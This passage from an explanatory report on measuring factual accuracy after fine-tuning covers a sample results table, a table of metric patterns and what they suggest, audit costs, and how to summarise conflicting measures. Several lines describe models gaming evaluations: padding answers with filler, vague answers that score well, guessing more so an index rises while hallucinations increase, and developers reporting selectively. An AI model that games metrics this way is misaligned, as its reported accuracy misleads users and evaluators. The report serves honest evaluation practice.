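| Relevant share of supported claims | 91% | 90% | −1 point (−3 to +1) | – | 100% |
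| Abstention rate | 3% | 9% | +6 points (+3 to +9) | 100% | 0% |
| Win rate against the base model | – | 48% | (44% to 52%) | 1% | 4% |
| Words per answer | 310 | 240 | −70 (−78 to −62) | – | 120 |

The baseline of obvious truths scores better than both models on the first four rows. Readers who see its column will know not to trust those rows without the win rate. The baseline also gets full marks for relevance because "this person was born" describes the person in the question.

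Below the table, the report should give the number and source of the prompts, the exact model versions, the decoding settings, the verifier and its evidence source, the judge, and the date of the test. It should also say how the program scored answers without claims. If a figure changes later, the developer should say what changed in the test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like this to become an industry norm. He wasn't surprised by the changes to Astra's figures, since model versions and grading settings often shift in the last days before a launch.

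### What common patterns suggest

A combination of changes often suggests an explanation but rarely proves one. The last column gives a check that could distinguish between the likely causes.

| Pattern after fine-tuning | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unsupported claims and fewer supported ones | The model writes less and may be no more reliable | Precision at the same number of claims |
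| Lower unsupported-claim rate, unchanged factual error rate | The model dropped claims that nobody could confirm | Whether the dropped claims were true |
| Higher precision, lower win rate | Vague or padded answers, or a judge that prefers length | Relevance, then a reading of the lost comparisons |
| More supported claims, lower relevance | Filler | The same scores without the irrelevant claims |
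| Higher win rate, higher factual error rate | More useful detail, or errors that the judge can't see | The judge's verdicts when it has evidence |
| Fewer errors, more refusals | More caution | Refusals on questions that the base model got right |
| More correct and more incorrect answers, fewer refusals | More guessing | The score with a penalty for errors |
| Fewer answers with errors, unchanged error rate per claim | Shorter answers | Number of claims per answer |
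| Every measure improves | A real gain, or one shared mistake in the measures | New prompts and an unrelated verifier |

The sample table fits the first two patterns and partly fits the sixth. Its win rate is close to 50%, so there is little sign that the judge penalized the shorter answers. Among the real cases, the version of FactGRPO trained without a judge fits the third pattern, and its answers about immigration law show that padding was at least part of the cause.

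The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 fits the pattern of more guessing. Claude Opus 5 is a similar case. The Decoder reported that it came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, while its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. A reader who saw only the index would have missed this, even though the index partly measures factual accuracy.

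### Cost and readability

Reporting the whole panel costs less than it might seem, because most of its metrics use the same work. The unsupported-claim rate and the number of supported claims both come from the verifier's labels, and the abstention rate and answer length can be computed from the answers alone. At the prices quoted in the previous section, verifying 1,000 answers costs about $67 to $500, depending on the evaluator.

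Human annotators cost more per claim, but they only need to check a sample. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, or roughly 12 cents per claim. At that rate, two annotators could both label 270 claims for about $65. Claims from many different answers take longer to check than claims about one person, especially with an open web search, but even at ten times the price the audit would cost about $650. That may be a burden for small teams, but it is far less than some training rewards cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, whereas their probes cost $3,818.

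Repeated training runs are the most expensive part of a good comparison, and a developer who publishes a single score needs them just as much as one who publishes several metrics.

Readability is the more serious objection, since most readers will remember only one number. Seven rows also leave room for the selective reporting described earlier. The table therefore needs a short summary above it that names the primary measure, gives its value before and after training, and mentions every measure that clearly got worse. A relative reduction shouldn't appear alone. In the sample table, "30% fewer unsupported claims per 100 claims" and "down from 40% to 28%" describe the same change, but only the second shows that more than a quarter of the claims still lack support.

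When the measures conflict, the summary should describe the conflict instead of averaging the measures. For the sample table, it could read: "Fine-tuning did not clearly change the share of claims that are false (14% before, 13% after). The share of unsupported claims fell from 40% to 28%, mostly because the model makes fewer claims that we could not confirm. Answers contain about a tenth fewer supported claims, and the model declines 9% of questions, up from 3%."

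This summary puts the factual error rate first because the developer in the example had named it as the primary measure before the test. A developer might fairly object that the summary undersells the model, since the average answer now contains 2.3 false claims instead of 3.4. The summary can include that drop as long as it adds that the model makes six fewer claims per answer. People who read whole answers will see fewer errors, but they have no clear reason to trust any single claim more than before.
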